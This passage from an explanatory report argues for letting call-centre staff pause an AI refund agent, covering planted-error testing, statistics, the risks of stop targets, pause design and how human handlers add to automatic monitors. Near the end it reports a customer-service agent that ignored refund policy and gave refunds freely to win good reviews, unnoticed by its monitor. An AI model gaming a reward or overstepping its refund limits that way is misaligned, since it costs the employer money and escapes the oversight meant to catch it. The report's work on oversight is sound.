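The agent would handle about 375,000 real cases in that time, so 20 planted ones would barely change how often handlers encountered an error. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. The time limit affects the result, since only about 10% of reports in the phishing study arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

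If staff stop the agent for 8 of the 20 errors, the estimated usage rate is 40%. Chance matters a great deal in such a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of plausible rates as

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If staff stopped 8 of 20 errors, the interval would run from about 22% to 61%, so a rise to 12 of 20 in the next quarter could easily be chance. If they stopped 40 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 31% and 50%.

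The interval doesn't account for flaws in the test's design. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, staff will appear more vigilant than they are. The calculation also treats each error as an independent test, so the interval would be misleading if one handler received five of them. As with any usage rate, the employer should report the false stops from the same three months alongside the result.

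A missed test should not automatically lead to a training page. In the phishing study, employees who were sent to such a page after a mistake later took more dangerous actions than those who were not. Some said the page made them feel safe, or that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The training was voluntary, so a mandatory course might work differently.

### Why a target number of stops would fail

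A manager who responds to a usage rate of 40% by setting a target for stops may push handlers to make false ones. Suppose the agent makes 20 serious errors a month and handlers stop it for 8 of them. If engineers then reduce the errors to 5, equally vigilant handlers will make only 2 correct stops, and would have to make 6 false ones to meet a target of 8. A handler who was behind at the end of the month could catch up by pausing a quiet queue.

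A target to keep stops low would be worse, because staff could meet it by ignoring errors. The United Steelworkers union warns that rewards for zero injuries can discourage people from reporting injuries. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Managers could manipulate the planted-error rate too, by choosing easy errors or warning their teams. Someone outside the contact centre should choose the errors, and nobody's bonus should depend on the result. The employer can safely set targets for its own duties, such as how quickly team leaders answer and how many stops receive a reply, as long as someone checks the quality of the replies.

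### Can a sudden stop cause a new failure?

Critics of a general stop right can point to process plants and runaway trains, where stopping one thing creates another danger. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem, since a badly timed stop can leave a payment unrecorded and lead to a second refund.

Escalator engineers have a partial solution. Perez explains that an escalator uses a "glide stop" for routine halts, which slows it gradually so that riders don't fall, and an immediate stop for emergencies. The handler's pause should work like the glide stop. The program takes no new cases and sends no new payments, but records any payment already sent. If it can't confirm a payment within 30 seconds, it gives the case to a person. Engineers should test the pause at every step of a refund before staff rely on it.

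Some systems can't be paused without causing harm. For an agent that adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor, a better model is California's rule for oil refineries, which Perez and United Steelworkers describe. Any employee, including a contractor's, can recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge can order one without management's permission. The employer must keep a record of each recommendation, so an operator can't quietly ignore it.

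### Will forty people stop it too often?

People do misuse stop controls. Perez cites Greater Anglia, a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. These incidents caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

Passengers are mostly anonymous, though, while handlers have to log in and work with the colleagues whose queue they pause. Honest mistakes are a more likely source of false stops. In the phishing study, 68% of reports were accurate, and software sorted most of the reports, leaving staff to decide on 689 of the 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the exercise, or about 1.5 a day.

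Because the pause is small, the design can tolerate many more false stops than assumed. If each handler had a 5% chance of making a false stop per shift, ten times the assumed rate, at least one would occur on 87% of days. The 600 false stops a year would cost £9,000, as much as six days of the single-queue fault. Each team leader would answer a false stop about twice a week.

If many handlers mistakenly pause the queue over the same legitimate refund, the screen probably explains it badly. If one handler makes most of the false stops, a team leader can review them with that person before considering whether any were made in bad faith. *Distributed Kill Switch* warns that a stop right will not last if every use opens a top-priority incident, so a ten-minute pause should need only a short log entry. If false stops are still too disruptive after these changes, the employer should try a smaller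 pause before removing the button.

### Do automatic monitors make people unnecessary?

Monitors will probably catch more errors than handlers do, just as Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers refused. Software can also compare thousands of cases and detect a gradual change that no handler could see. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. The contact centre should have software that blocks a second refund on the same order.

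But a monitor can miss an error that its designers did not anticipate. According to Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. TinyFish, a software vendor, adds in its newsletter that the agent had linked a refund to a good review and begun giving refunds freely to get more good reviews. Satisfaction scores rose, and the monitoring system registered no problem. A monitor that compared each refund with the policy might have caught this, so the case is evidence only against relying on one measure. Neither account shows that frontline staff noticed the problem.

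The phishing study provides better evidence that people can catch what software misses. Over five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails that had got past the company's filters. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

Amazon's job advertisement *Sr. Manager, Program Management, WorldWide Andon Cord* says that frontline customer-service staff can remove a product from the website if they suspect a problem, and that automated systems can also remove products.

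A call handler has information that may never enter the refund system. A customer may mention that the supposedly lost parcel arrived yesterday, or ask why the agent promised a refund that the company does not offer. Several callers may describe the same odd conversation. The handler may know that a shop changed its returns policy that morning, while the agent and the monitor still use the old one.

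The employer can test how much handlers add to the monitor by making half of the planted errors visible in the payment record and the other half detectable only from what the test caller says. If the monitor catches nearly all of the first kind and handlers catch some of the second, the employer needs both. If handlers miss nearly all of the second kind, the employer should improve their screens and drills before relying on handlers as a safeguard.
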